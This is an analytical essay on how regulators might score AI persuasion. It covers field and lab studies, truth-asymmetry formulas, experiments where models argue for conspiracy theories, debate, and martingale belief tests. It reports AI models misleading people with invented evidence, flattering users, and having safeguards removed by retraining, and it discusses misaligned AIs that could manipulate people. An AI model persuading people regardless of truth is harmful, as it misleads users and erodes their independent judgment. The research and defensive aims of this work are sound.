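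The two percentiles aren't strictly comparable, because OpenAI's raters graded arguments about other people's opinions. People on ChangeMyView also ask strangers to argue with them, so the covert accounts didn't have to compete for attention the way a campaign does. But ethical rules prevent most researchers from using lies like these on participants, so an unscrupulous operator could be more persuasive than a laboratory score suggests.

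Attention may also become less of an obstacle. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* describes an AI that could target a person, their close allies and everything they see on social media. The person could not avoid it even if they tried, so it could influence them without their ever agreeing to a conversation. An experiment that gives one person one chatbot can't reproduce this, because the participant's friends and other sources of information remain independent of the chatbot. This argument is about future systems, though, so Tadepalli could still be right about present ones.

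People also ask AI for advice, which gives it their attention from the start. *What Would Jeeves Do?* (Gorodnichenko and Heil, 2026) surveyed about 4,000 Americans and had some of them talk with an AI assistant about inflation for up to five minutes. Most asked about their household budgets, and the AI generally recommended spending less. The advice changed how people's expectations of inflation affected their planned and actual spending, but it left their understanding of economics and their explanations of inflation largely unchanged. A test that measured only those beliefs would have found almost no influence. Tadepalli restricts his argument to political and social media persuasion, so influence through advice could be growing without contradicting him.

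### How the setting changes the score

Even within an experiment, the same model can be more or less persuasive depending on what people think they are talking to. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes studies by Tomaino and Jung in which participants discussed matters of opinion, such as whether morning or evening exercise is better. A language model wrote all the replies, but some participants believed they were talking to an AI and others to a human. Those who thought their partner was an AI argued back less and were persuaded more.

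In pilot studies, participants rated AI as harder to persuade than people. Many saw little point in arguing with it because they thought it couldn't hold an opinion or that its position was fixed in advance. Stanford GSB's *AI Writes Persuasive Political Messages. Could They Change Your Mind?* describes consistent results from experiments in which people were more open to an opposing political message when they thought it came from an AI.

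Telling people about the AI's purpose has the opposite effect. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reports a July 2026 experiment in which 1,500 people in the UK talked to a chatbot that argued for a policy on behalf of a campaign. The same chatbot was less persuasive when a notice disclosed that it was meant to persuade.

These results complicate the comparison between AI and human debaters, because Hackenburg and colleagues did not tell participants whether their partner was a machine. If Tomaino's finding holds for politics, the AI might have done even better had participants been told it was an AI. It might have done worse if the label had also disclosed its aim. A regulator should therefore test a system with the labels and notices that its users will see.

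Whether a conversation is spoken is also part of the setting. *The AI's Poker Face* (Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in which 616 people rated, from 0 to 10, whether feminism had not gone far enough or had gone too far. Three groups then talked aloud with GPT-4o for about ten minutes. The researchers told the model to maintain that feminism had not gone far enough when talking with one group and that it had gone too far with another, and they gave it no position for the third. A control group recorded their own views without talking to an AI.

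The researchers didn't tell GPT-4o to persuade anyone, but it still shifted opinions towards whichever position it held, and the shift was larger on the pro-feminist side. The version with no assigned position also moved people in a pro-feminist direction. GPT-4o flattered or accommodated nearly everyone, but this wasn't associated with how far their opinions moved.

A test that instructs a model to argue for a position does not measure the influence the model has without such instructions. Kalla's field experiment does not measure it either, because the comparison group used an unmodified chatbot. If both chatbots pushed users in the same direction by default, that push would cancel out of the 0.034 figure. Measuring it would require a comparison with people who used no chatbot.

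Frantzi and colleagues had no group that typed, so their study can't show whether speech is more persuasive than text. Another voice experiment can't show this either. Век's *Эксперимент с ИИ-звонками* (2026), a Russian newspaper's account of a study in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, reports that GPT-4o phoned about 4,300 Americans for two or three minutes each and argued against their views on defence spending or aid to the poor. On average they moved towards its position, and using a male or female voice made no significant difference. The participants expected an AI, though, so the result doesn't show how many voters would stay on the line if one called unannounced.

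### Capping capability or capping influence

A cap on tested capability is much easier to apply. A developer can run the test before release, another laboratory can repeat it, and the result doesn't depend on how many customers the product attracts. But such a cap could bar a system that would hardly influence anyone in practice, while allowing a less persuasive assistant that millions of people consult every day.

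A cap on realised influence is closer to the harm a law would be meant to prevent. To measure that influence, a developer could randomly assign consenting users to different versions of a chatbot and ask for their views weeks later, much as Kalla did. Detecting an effect of 0.034 standard deviations with 80 percent power would take about 4,900 people per version, on the same assumptions as before. A large developer could recruit that many, but only after the system was in use. The comparison would also leave out any influence users pass on to everyone else, because people in the comparison group would hear it too.

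For ordinary assistants and campaign tools, a high laboratory score should probably trigger a field test instead of an automatic ban. The eight-week experiment suggests that most of the persuasive force a chatbot shows in testing may never affect its users, and a regulator can usually restrict a product later if that turns out to be wrong. But if people can't avoid a system, or it advises on an irreversible decision, a regulator should cap its tested capability, even if that bars some harmless systems, because field evidence could arrive too late to help.

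## Scoring whether persuasion depends on truth, where the answer is known

A single score for persuasive force can't distinguish a system that persuades people because it has good evidence from one that could talk them into anything. A regulator can tell the two apart by having the system argue each side of a question with a known answer.

Forethought's *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* (Finnveden, 2024) uses the term "asymmetric persuasion" for how much better an AI is at persuading people of true claims than of claims in general. Finnveden wants this difference to be large, because people are usually better off believing what is true.

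### Separating the effect of truth from the rest

Finnveden gives no formula, and the arithmetic here is only an illustration of how a regulator might build one. The regulator collects questions with a ground truth, meaning an answer established independently of the persuader and the audience. A coin toss decides whether the AI argues for the true or the false side with each participant, so that it can't choose whichever is easier. A control group talks about something unrelated. Afterwards everyone rates how strongly they favour the true side, from 0 to 100. Let the average rating be a among people who heard the true side argued, b among those who heard the false side, and c in the control group. The shifts towards the assigned side are

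T = a − c when that side is true, and F = c − b when it is false.

If truth helps the persuader on one side as much as it hurts on the other, the two shifts split into

truth-independent persuasion = (T + F)/2

half the truth asymmetry = (T − F)/2.

Here are two imaginary systems:

| System | T | F | Truth-independent persuasion | Half the truth asymmetry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 | 9 | 10.5 | 1.5 |
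| B | 14 | 2 | 8 | 6 |

System A is almost as persuasive when arguing for falsehoods as for truths, while System B is persuasive mainly when it is right. A cap of 9 points on truth-independent persuasion would bar A and allow B. A cap of 13 points on the largest shift would do the reverse, allowing the system that is better at misleading people.

Under this split, a system with a T of 20 and an F of 0 would score 10 on truth-independent persuasion and fail the cap of 9, even though it can't move anyone towards a falsehood. A regulator who finds this unacceptable could cap F instead. But the average can be calculated without knowing which side is true, because swapping T and F doesn't change it.

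The average also doesn't depend on the control group, because c cancels when we add T and F, leaving a − b. The truth asymmetry is a + b − 2c, so any error in the control group's rating counts twice. With 500 people in each of the three groups, and the same spread of opinion as in the earlier sample-size example, the margin of error would be about 1.0 point for truth-independent persuasion and 1.7 for half the truth asymmetry. The test would show that A exceeds the cap of 9, but not that A has any truth asymmetry. B would only just pass, because its interval reaches the cap.

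### Arguing for and against conspiracy theories

The Forethought essay cites encouraging early evidence from the "web of lies" test in *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities*, in which the models of the time seemed significantly better at persuading people of true things than false ones. A much larger set of experiments has since found no consistent advantage for true claims.

Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, ran four studies with 3,996 American adults. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, such as the idea that 9/11 was an inside job, and rated its truth from 0 to 100. The researchers kept only those who rated it between 25 and 75. An AI then randomly argued either for or against the theory in a text chat that typically lasted five to ten minutes. A fact-checking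 AI classified 91 percent of the theories as false and 2 percent as true, so arguing against them was nearly always arguing for the truth.

The first study used a version of GPT-4o with its safeguards removed, and the second used the ordinary version. The third used the ordinary version with an instruction to make only accurate and truthful arguments. The fourth used newer models with their normal safeguards. In every study except the third, the prompt allowed the AI to invent evidence. The table applies the split to the reported changes in belief.

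| Model | T (against the theory) | F (for the theory) | Truth-independent persuasion | Half the truth asymmetry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, safeguards removed | 12.1 | 13.6 | 12.9 | −0.8 |
| GPT-4o | 12.9 | 11.9 | 12.4 | 0.5 |
| GPT-4o, told to be accurate | 11.0 | 4.6 | 7.8 | 3.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 17.1 | 23.2 | 20.2 | −3.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 25.3 | 16.1 | 20.7 | 4.6 |
| Grok 4 | 18.5 | 20.9 | 19.7 | −1.2 |

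Only the version of GPT-4o that had to be accurate would pass a cap of 9 on truth-independent persuasion. The studies had no control group, because earlier work with the same method found almost no change in people who chatted about an unrelated topic. If beliefs drifted anyway, the drift would cancel out of the truth-independent column but distort the last one.

The fourth study also tested OpenAI's GPT-5.2. When instructed to promote the theory, the model argued against it in 62.5 percent of conversations and refused outright in another 15.6 percent. Belief in the theories fell by 14 points, so F was −14. This model would exceed the cap of 9 only if T were above 32 points.

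Making more false claims did not make a model better at promoting conspiracies. When the models argued for conspiracies, 88.6 percent of Gemini's claims were false, compared with 40.7 percent of Claude's, yet Claude persuaded people more. Gemini complied with the instruction to promote conspiracies slightly less often, which may explain part of the difference.

Arguing for the truth produced more large changes in belief, which the averages don't show. In the first study, 16 percent of people who heard the case against their theory moved by at least 40 points, compared with 7 percent of those who heard the case for it. Slight changes were less common among those who heard the case against it. However, participants rated the AI that promoted conspiracies as more informative and its arguments as stronger, and their trust in AI rose a little more after talking to it. A developer that relied on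 user ratings would therefore have rewarded the misleading version.

### Accuracy instructions, corrections and sharing

Telling GPT-4o to be accurate made it about two thirds less effective at promoting conspiracy theories and left it about as effective as before at arguing against them. With this instruction, GPT-4o didn't promote the theory in about 15 percent of the conversations where it was supposed to, and it often ended up arguing against the theory as it laid out accurate facts. When it did promote the theory, it kept 64 percent of its previous effect, because carefully selected true facts can also mislead.

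Costello and colleagues compared separate studies rather than randomising this instruction, and the participants who got the accurate version were about 11 years younger on average. Age didn't predict how much people's views changed across all four studies pooled, so it probably doesn't explain much of the drop. A bigger limitation is that the instruction helps only if whoever writes the prompt wants the AI to be accurate.

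Corrections worked well. After the AI had promoted a theory, the researchers told participants that it had probably given them false information, and a second AI rebutted its false claims. In the first study, belief fell by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below where it had started. In the fourth study, participants also received corrections of false claims the AI had made while arguing against a theory, and the effect of those arguments persisted. But these corrections came within minutes, from an AI that had the full transcript of the conversation. People misled outside an experiment may get no correction, or get it months later from a source they don't trust.

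The difference between arguing for and against the truth was largest in what people were willing to share. In the fourth study, participants wrote a mock social media post about their theory before and after the conversation, and rated how likely they were to publish it. After the AI argued against the theory, the share who would publish a supportive post fell by 23.9 percentage points, and the share who would publish a critical one rose by 22.2. When Claude or Grok promoted the theory, the share who would publish a supportive post rose by less than 9 points, which was not quite statistically significant. Gemini had no detectable effect. Counting only conversations in which the AI followed its instructions, arguing for the truth changed posting about three times as much as arguing against it.

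Costello and colleagues suggest that people are more careful about sharing content that might be false, because it can damage their reputation. If so, people might spread false beliefs less easily than an AI can create them. The posts were hypothetical, though, and someone can vote based on a false belief without posting about it.

Conspiracy theories are also an unusual kind of falsehood. The case for a secret plot may be more interesting than the case against it, and participants reported learning more from it. The results might therefore understate truth's advantage on duller subjects.

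### Quizzes with known answers

In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) avoided that problem by using quiz questions. Participants earned money for correct answers. On each question, a persuader argued for either the right or the wrong answer, chosen at random. The persuader was either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a human who was paid a bonus for persuading participants. A control group took the quiz alone.

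People chose Claude's answer 88.6 percent of the time when it was right and 45.7 percent when it was wrong. That gap overstates how much being right helped Claude persuade. The control group got 70.2 percent of answers right without any help, so many people would have agreed with Claude's correct answers anyway. Compared with the control group, Claude raised accuracy by 12.2 percentage points when it argued for the right answer and lowered it by 15.1 when it argued for the wrong one. The human persuaders moved accuracy by 7.8 points in each direction.

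Measured in percentage points, neither kind of persuader did better when arguing for the truth. But there was much less room to move people towards the truth, because only 29.8 percent of answers would have been wrong without Claude. By the persuasion rate, Claude persuaded 12.2/29.8, or 41 percent, of those who would have been wrong, and 15.1/70.2, or 22 percent, of those who would have been right. In log-odds, the two shifts are almost equal, at 0.69 and 0.65. The same data could therefore be reported as showing that arguing for the truth made Claude slightly less persuasive, made no difference, or nearly doubled its success. As with opinions, using questions that divide the control group about evenly would reduce this problem.

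People also became warier of Claude as the quiz went on. Its success at persuading them of wrong answers fell by about 1.6 points per question, with no clear drop for right answers. A test with one conversation per person would miss the part of the truth asymmetry that comes from people noticing that a persuader has misled them.

People may need to be shown the right answers to notice that an AI has been wrong. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants discussed five reasoning and science questions with an AI. In one experiment, the AI argued in the last conversation against an answer that the participant had confidently got right. When participants saw the correct answer after each conversation, the AI persuaded 67 percent of them if it had been right in the first four conversations, and 21 percent if it had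 been wrong in all four. When they didn't see the correct answers, the figures were 38 and 48 percent respectively, and the difference was not significant.

A further experiment compared GPT-5 with human persuaders. GPT-5 succeeded 78 percent of the time when its assigned answer was true and 63 percent when it was false, a gap that narrowly missed statistical significance. For humans, the figures were 65 and 33 percent. When people defended a false answer that they had thought was false, they succeeded only 26 percent of the time. If truth has an advantage in human argument partly because people are poor liars, AI could weaken that advantage even if it is no more persuasive than people when it is right.

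### Whether the audience or the persuader favours the truth

A truth asymmetry can arise because listeners notice bad arguments, or because the persuader is reluctant to make them. Across the experiments by Jones and colleagues, AI persuaders gave up their position in 8 percent of conversations where it was false, and in only 1 of 1,467 where it was true. Nearly half of these concessions came from one question, about a sourdough starter that doubles in size every day. The AI gave up 54 percent of the time when it had to argue that the starter would reach half of its day-10 size on day 5, when the correct answer is day 9.

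The distinction matters because GPT-5.2's reluctance to promote conspiracies may not last. Anyone who can retrain a model can remove its reluctance, as FAR.AI did with GPT-4o. A regulator who wants to know how far a system could mislead people should therefore also calculate F from only the conversations in which the system tried to persuade. This comparison could still be biased, since the AI may give up mainly with the listeners who are hardest to persuade.

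The Forethought essay suggests another test, which measures an AI's influence when nobody has assigned it a side. People talk to an AI about a subject as they normally would, then answer related questions whose answers are known. If they do worse than people who didn't talk to it, the AI may be systematically misleading them, whether or not anyone told it to.

### How the choice of claims decides the score

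Jones and colleagues pooled 677 conversations in which an AI disagreed with the participant. How much more persuasive the AI was when it was right depended on how confident people were beforehand, on a scale where 0 percent is a pure guess. Among people who were 50 percent confident, the AI persuaded an estimated 83 percent when it was right and 82 percent when it was wrong. At 90 percent confidence, the estimates were 77 and 60 percent. Confidence reduced persuasion much more among people who were right than among people who were wrong, perhaps because people who are confidently right often know something that exposes the false argument.

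A developer could use this to choose its own score. Suppose people feel 50 percent confident about nine in ten questions in a test and 90 percent confident about the rest. The gap between T and F would be about 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 17, or 2.6 points. Reversing the proportions would raise it to 15.4 points without any change to the AI.

The same pattern may explain why Costello and colleagues found no consistent truth advantage. They recruited people who were unsure, so that existing believers and sceptics wouldn't distort the comparison. A rating of 75 out of 100 corresponds roughly to 50 percent confidence on the other scale, so none of their participants were confident enough for a truth advantage to be likely. Their result is a good guide to how well AI can persuade undecided people, but not to whether it could talk people out of something they know well.

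The score also depends on the subject tested. Costello and colleagues estimated the gap in final belief between people who heard the case for a theory and people who heard the case against it, which equals T + F. The gap was 38.7 points for the theory that 9/11 was an inside job and 18.3 for the theory of a cover-up at Area 51, an American air base. Halving these gaps gives truth-independent scores of about 19 and 9. A cap of 15 would therefore bar the AI if the regulator tested it on 9/11 but allow it if the test used Area 51.

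Trick questions can also bias the score. Jones and colleagues designed their questions to be hard, and students in a preliminary test got only 47 percent right when choosing between two options. On some of these questions the wrong answer is more intuitive, which helps anyone arguing for it, whereas a list of well-known facts would help anyone arguing for the truth.

A fair test should use the same questions for T and F, so that differences between topics aren't mistaken for an effect of truth. It should also report results separately for confident and unsure participants, because a single average depends on the mix of the two. If the law can use only one number, it should probably be the result for unsure participants. Persuaders are most likely to target these people, and their own knowledge protects them least.

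### Finding arguments that work for either side

A test of this kind shows how much truth-independent persuasion a system is capable of, but not which arguments produce it. Tom Davidson proposed a way to find out in *Let's use AI to harden human defenses against AI manipulation?* (2022). He calls a technique symmetric if it persuades people of falsehoods almost as well as of truths, and asymmetric if it works much better for truths. His method has four steps:

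1. In a secure setting, train a "persuader" AI to convince people of statements that the researchers know to be true or false, using manipulation if that helps.
2. Have an "analyser" AI study the conversations and describe the techniques in terms that people can check.
3. Train simpler "detector" AIs to recognise those techniques.
4. Use the detectors to warn people, monitor chatbots, and train other AI systems to avoid symmetric techniques.

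The researchers then repeat the process with people who have a detector, so the persuader has to find new techniques. Davidson expects the persuader to end up relying on asymmetric techniques when its statement is true and on imitations of them when the statement is false. The outcome would depend on whether the detectors can spot the imitations. Developers would release the detectors but never the trained persuader.

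Jones and colleagues did something like the second step by having an AI label the strategies in 3,563 conversations. When AI persuaders defended false answers, they used less mathematics and fewer general principles, and more often began by acknowledging the other person's view. Flattery was associated with success even after the researchers controlled for whether the persuader was right, so it may be a symmetric technique. However, they didn't assign flattery at random, and Frantzi and colleagues found no link between flattery and opinion change in their voice conversations. To settle this, researchers would need to tell some persuaders to flatter and others not to, have both groups argue both sides of each question, and compare T and F for each group.

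Davidson imagines a detector that alerts a user to a technique that is three times as common when an AI is lying. How alarmed the user should be depends on how often AI systems lie. If half of all arguments support falsehoods, an argument that uses the technique has a 75 percent chance of supporting a falsehood. If only one in ten does, the chance is 25 percent, and most of the detector's warnings would be about honest arguments.

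The method has other limits, several of which Davidson raises himself. Techniques that work on trivia may not be the ones an AI would use to defend its own code, so he would prefer to test the people who supervise the system, using statements close to its real work. An AI can also manipulate people by leaving things out, which a search for techniques in a single conversation would not find. If the research leaked before the defences were ready, it could also show manipulators which techniques work. Davidson thought the benefits might be fairly large or close to zero, and that finding out would require experiments.

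### Debate as a way to cancel truth-independent persuasion

Debate deals with symmetric techniques by giving them to both sides. Two AI systems argue for opposite answers, and a human or AI judge decides between them. If the effects added up, truth-independent persuasion would cancel and the judge would move T − F points towards the truth. That would be 3 points for two copies of the imaginary system A and 12 points for two copies of system B. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.6 debating a conspiracy theory would move people 6 points away from the truth.

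The effects may not add up, because a debater can expose its opponent's false claims. The corrections in the first conspiracy study give some idea of how much this might matter. If the two effects had added up, people would have ended up 1.5 points more convinced of the theory than at the start, but they ended up 5.8 points less convinced. The correcting AI had an unfair advantage, since the researchers had already told people they had probably been misled.

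The best-known early experiments are in Khan and colleagues' *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024). Two debaters argued for different answers over successive rounds, and the design included swapping the answers they defended. More persuasive debaters led judges to more truthful answers, so a simple cap on persuasive force might bar the systems that make the best debaters.

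*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) later tested debate on people with differing prior beliefs, who judged disputed claims about COVID-19. Debate guided them towards accurate answers better than "consultancy", in which a single AI advises the judge, and it led fewer people to abandon a correct belief. The benefit varied with what people already believed and how strongly. Human judges reached 70.1 percent accuracy with debate, and AI judges that imitated people with particular backgrounds and beliefs reached 78.5 percent.

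*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) recorded what judges believed before the debate, so that prior knowledge wouldn't be mistaken for an effect of the debate. Human accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 percent. The paper also says the benefit carried over to related topics, where accuracy rose from 50.6 to 58.4 percent, but the p-value for that increase was 1.0, so it is no evidence of carryover. AI judges weaker than the debaters didn't improve. A regulator measuring the benefit of debate therefore can't assume that cheap AI judges can replace people, even though AI judges did better than people on the COVID-19 claims.

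Debate helped people in both studies, but they were still wrong about 30 percent of the time in one and 42 percent in the other. Debate also protects people only if they hear both sides, and someone using a chatbot at home usually hears just one.

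## Scoring persuasion where no answer is agreed

A regulator can score a persuader on a quiz question by looking up the answer, but the moral and philosophical questions that a long reflection is meant to address have no agreed answers. Barnes warned that it is easier to train an AI to be persuasive than to be correct, and Dai replied that this gap is probably widest in philosophy. Raters can easily say whether a philosophical argument persuaded them, but nobody can score whether it is correct, because people have little idea what makes such an argument correct. Dai therefore thinks that defending against AI persuasion requires progress in metaphilosophy, the study of what philosophy is and what counts as doing it well.

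### What a two-sided test can still measure

When a coin toss decides which side an AI argues, the average of how far it moves people towards each side doesn't depend on which side is true, so a regulator can use that average on moral questions too. Suppose an AI moves people 14 points against eating meat when it argues against it, and 2 points in favour when it argues in favour. A regulator could cap the average, 8 points, without taking a position on eating meat.

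The gap between 14 and 2 is much harder to interpret. It might mean that eating meat really is wrong, that the AI argued half-heartedly for the other side, or that participants had more room to move in one direction.

An AI that gives good reasons for both views can have the same average as one that pressures people into either view.

### Christiano's yardstick and Dai's question

Christiano and Dai tried to work out how to recognise manipulation on questions with no agreed answer. Christiano had described a future in which people's AI systems read incoming messages first and tell them what effect the sender intends. Senders would also put down a deposit or accept legal liability, so a manipulative message would cost them even if the recipient noticed the harm only later.

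Dai asked about an attacker who tells their AI to talk to Christiano in their name, perhaps for a very long time, until he adopts a certain moral theory and starts spreading it to his friends. Each message would look like part of an ordinary conversation about ethics, so it isn't clear what a filter could flag.

Dai himself suggested that Christiano's AI could model what Dai would naturally say and treat any departure from it as suspicious, but this worried him. People who think hard about ethics sometimes change their minds in surprising ways, and Dai's own AI might then warn him that mentioning his new view to Christiano could get him blocked. Moral progress would depend more on what the filters predicted than on what people worked out. If the filters were bad to begin with, people might not trust one another enough to improve them.

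Christiano preferred to look at a message's effects instead of modelling the sender. He suggested asking how far the message moves the reader from idealised deliberation, roughly the thinking a person would do with enough time, good information and nobody trying to steer them. He also argued that the defender has no built-in disadvantage. If an attacker's AI writes many messages and picks the one it expects to manipulate the reader best, an equally capable AI on the reader's side can make the same prediction and discount the effect.

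Dai asked how an AI would compute the distance from idealised deliberation. The attack he had in mind might rest on a false philosophical claim, and neither Christiano nor his AI could detect the error without knowing which kinds of reasoning reliably lead to philosophical truth.

Christiano answered with a simple case that involves three judgments:

- X, what he would conclude after idealised deliberation
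- X′, what he actually concludes
- X″, his AI's best guess at X after seeing X′

Suppose an attacker sends a message to distort X′, hoping to shift X″ as well. The message will raise Christiano's confidence in a moral theory by 20 points whether or not he would accept the theory after idealised deliberation. If his AI can predict this as well as the attacker can, then when his confidence rises from 50 to 70, it subtracts the 20 points and leaves its own guess unchanged. More generally, the attacker can't expect to push X″ in a particular direction, because such an AI has already allowed for every effect the attacker can predict.

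A regulator who knew X could use it as an answer key and calculate truth asymmetry for a moral question just as for a quiz question. But the argument doesn't supply X, and it protects the AI's guess rather than the person. Christiano would still be 70 percent confident in the theory unless his AI had kept the message from him or later talked him out of the theory.

He conceded that nobody has defined the idealised process, and that an AI deferring to a person is quite different from an AI treating that person's judgment as evidence. He also conceded that other people's views are evidence about X too, so an attacker might exploit knowledge of those people that the defender lacks.

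Christiano then considered an attacker who thinks of several things a person might plausibly say and sends the one that pushes the recipient furthest towards a target view. If the effects of honest messages average zero, with a standard deviation of 1 point, an attacker who always picks the best of ten gains about 1.5 points per message, or about 30 points over 20 messages. Twenty honest messages would rarely add up to more than 9 points either way, so a defender who knew this would soon notice the attack.

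But if the target view is correct, honest discussion might also move people towards it by 1.5 points per message. The defender never sees the nine messages the attacker discards each time, and so may not be able to tell the two situations apart. Christiano thinks this can happen only when the right conclusion depends on something that other people know and he and his AI don't.

The exchange produced no way to compute the distance from idealised deliberation. Christiano thought that defending people against manipulation wasn't especially hard in principle, but might still be too hard for civilisation. He preferred to put off moral deliberation until rapid technological change was over, and in the meantime to have AI systems disregard untrusted messages as evidence about what is good. He worried most that people would keep arguing online and tell their AI systems not to protect them.

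A regulator could use a real process as a stand-in for the ideal one. One randomly chosen group might spend a month hearing and discussing both sides while another talks only to the AI, and the regulator would then compare the two groups' final views. This would give a number, but somebody has to choose the process, and people who already reason badly might choose a bad one.

### A test based on how beliefs move

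Probability theory offers a test that needs neither an answer key nor an ideal process. If you think a moral claim is 60 percent likely to be true, but expect to think it 70 percent likely after tomorrow's conversation, you should already be at 70 percent. So a rational person's expected future belief equals their present one:

E[π_{t+1} | π_0, …, π_t] = π_t

Here π_t is the probability the person gives the claim at time t. They may well expect to change their mind but can't predict in which direction. A sequence with this property is a martingale, and Christiano's simple case relies on the same property.

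The two-sided average also has a clearer meaning if listeners know that a coin toss chose the AI's side, because the AI's position is then no evidence of which side is right. Perfectly rational listeners would allow for this, and over many questions their average movement towards the AI's side would be zero. Real people can't fully anticipate arguments they have never heard, so a cap of zero would be far too strict and would probably rule out most human advocates. But the average still measures how much people's final beliefs depend on the coin toss.

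The economists Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, used the martingale property to build a test of how much beliefs move in total. They measure uncertainty as π(1 − π), which is highest at 0.5 and zero at certainty, and compare two quantities:

movement = Σ(π_{t+1} − π_t)²

uncertainty reduction = π_0(1 − π_0) − π_T(1 − π_T)

For a rational person these are equal on average, whatever kind of evidence arrives. People who change their minds a lot should, on average, be learning a lot. The proof is short, because for a single step, movement minus uncertainty reduction simplifies to

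(2π_t − 1)(π_t − π_{t+1}),

and a rational person's expected value for π_t − π_{t+1} is zero.

In one of their examples, someone watches two coin tosses and wants to know whether both will be heads. The belief starts at 0.25, so the uncertainty is 0.1875. If the first toss is tails, the belief falls to 0 and the movement is 0.0625. If it is heads, the belief rises to 0.5 and then goes to either 0 or 1, and the total movement is 0.3125 either way. Tails and heads are equally likely, so the average movement is 0.1875, which equals the uncertainty the tosses removed.

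Now compare two people whose beliefs about a moral claim change over four conversations:

| Beliefs | Movement | Uncertainty reduction |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.6, 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 | 0.04 | 0.16 |
| 0.5, 0.9, 0.5, 0.9, 0.5 | 0.64 | 0 |

The person whose belief climbs steadily becomes much more certain with very little movement, while the one whose belief swings back and forth moves a great deal and ends up no more certain. If many people followed either pattern, something would be wrong with how they were forming beliefs.

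Neither person's record by itself proves irrational updating. Suppose a belief starts at 0.5 and rises by 0.1 after each conversation unless a decisive objection sends it to 0. A rational person would reach 0.9 in five cases out of nine, and the drops to 0 in the other four would keep the average at 0.5. Augenblick and Rabin show that one person's small, steady steps can't establish irrationality however long they continue. If someone kept swinging between 0.5 and 0.9, it would take about 13 swings for the bound Augenblick and Rabin prove to rule out rational updating with 95 percent confidence.

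Only averages over many people count, and those people must be considering many different questions, because a thousand people who hear the same excellent argument may all move the same way for the same good reason. Augenblick and Rabin's rule of thumb is that the squared movements in a sample should add up to at least 3. If each conversation moves a belief by 10 percentage points, it adds 0.01 to that sum, so a test would need about 300 conversations.

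### What the movement test misses

The movement test can miss a steady push in one direction, which is a serious weakness for measuring persuasion. Suppose an AI moves half its audience from 0.3 to 0.4 and the other half from 0.7 to 0.8. Movement exceeds uncertainty reduction by 0.04 for each person who starts at 0.3 and falls short by 0.04 for each person who starts at 0.7. These differences average to zero, although the AI persuaded everyone. The statistic detects a tendency to move towards or away from 0.5, and Augenblick and Rabin say other tests are better at detecting drift towards one side.

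The score also excludes any change that starts at exactly 0.5, because 2π − 1 is then zero. An AI could move every undecided person from 0.5 to 0.75 in one conversation without affecting the score. A regulator would therefore have to report the average shift as well.

People who start with the wrong beliefs can fail the test by reasoning well. Someone who is 90 percent sure of a mistaken moral view and gradually corrects it will tend to move towards the middle, which counts as excess movement. A long reflection would presumably involve many such corrections.

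People can also pass the test while an AI misleads them. Augenblick and Rabin note that someone who never receives certain evidence can still update rationally on the rest, so hiding a whole category of evidence from an AI's users might not affect the score. Someone who reasons consistently from absurd moral premises would also pass.

People fail this test even when no one is trying to persuade them. Augenblick and Rabin applied it to more than 3,000 forecasters who gave probabilities for nearly 300 geopolitical events, and found 20 percent more movement than uncertainty reduction. In *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021) found that people overreact to weak evidence and underreact to strong evidence. An AI that offers many weak points might therefore cause excess movement, while one that offers a single strong argument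 might cause too little. A control group would show how far people depart from rational updating without a persuader.

Careless answers also raise the score. If the random error in each rating has a standard deviation of 10 points, it adds about 0.02 to the excess movement at each step. A real 10-point change adds only 0.01 to movement, so the errors could easily hide the effect of a typical conversation.

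A more basic problem with moral questions is that the test treats ratings as probabilities. Someone who rates their support for a policy at 70 out of 100 isn't saying the policy has a 70 percent chance of being right. If Torges is correct that changing values is different from learning facts, there may be no probability to report. A regulator could instead ask people how likely they are to support the policy after hearing both sides for a month, then ask at the end of the month whether they support it. The rating would then be a forecast the regulator could check.

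### The Martingale Score

He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, used the martingale property to test how AI models reason. They had a model think through a question, and a second model read the reasoning and estimated how strongly the first believed each answer as it went along. They then fitted a line to the changes in belief:

change in belief = β₀ + β₁ × prior belief

The score is the slope, β₁, which should be zero for a rational reasoner. A positive slope means a model tends to become more confident in whatever it already leaned towards, which He and colleagues call belief entrenchment.

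They tested six models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1, on forecasting questions, moral and political opinions from ChangeMyView, and decisions whether to accept scientific papers. When a model reasoned alone, the slope was positive in 51 of 54 combinations of model, subject and instructions. It averaged 0.037 for forecasting, 0.086 for paper reviews and 0.103 for ChangeMyView. At 0.103, a model that starts 20 points more confident than another will move about 2 points further in that direction at each step of reasoning. Telling models to think critically barely reduced the average slope across all subjects.

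He and colleagues checked the score against accuracy where answers existed. In forecasting, setups with steeper slopes made worse predictions. Compared with answering 50 percent every time, models did slightly better when the slope was near zero and worse when it was about 0.04. The researchers did not show such a relationship for paper reviews, which they suspect is because acceptance decisions are noisy. The slope was steepest on ChangeMyView, where there are no answers to check it against.

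The score could also apply to people who talk to a persuasive AI, but a regulator would need the intercept, β₀, as well as the slope. If an AI moves everyone 10 points towards its side, the slope is zero and the whole effect appears in the intercept. The slope would show whether an AI was making supporters more supportive and opponents more opposed.

Errors in measuring belief also affect the slope, because a rating that is too high by chance tends to be lower next time. If people's true views have a standard deviation of 27 points and the random errors have a standard deviation of 9, the slope will be about −0.1 even if nobody changes their mind. That is as large as the entrenchment on ChangeMyView, but in the opposite direction. Such errors therefore can't explain the positive slopes that He and colleagues found, though they could hide entrenchment in people.

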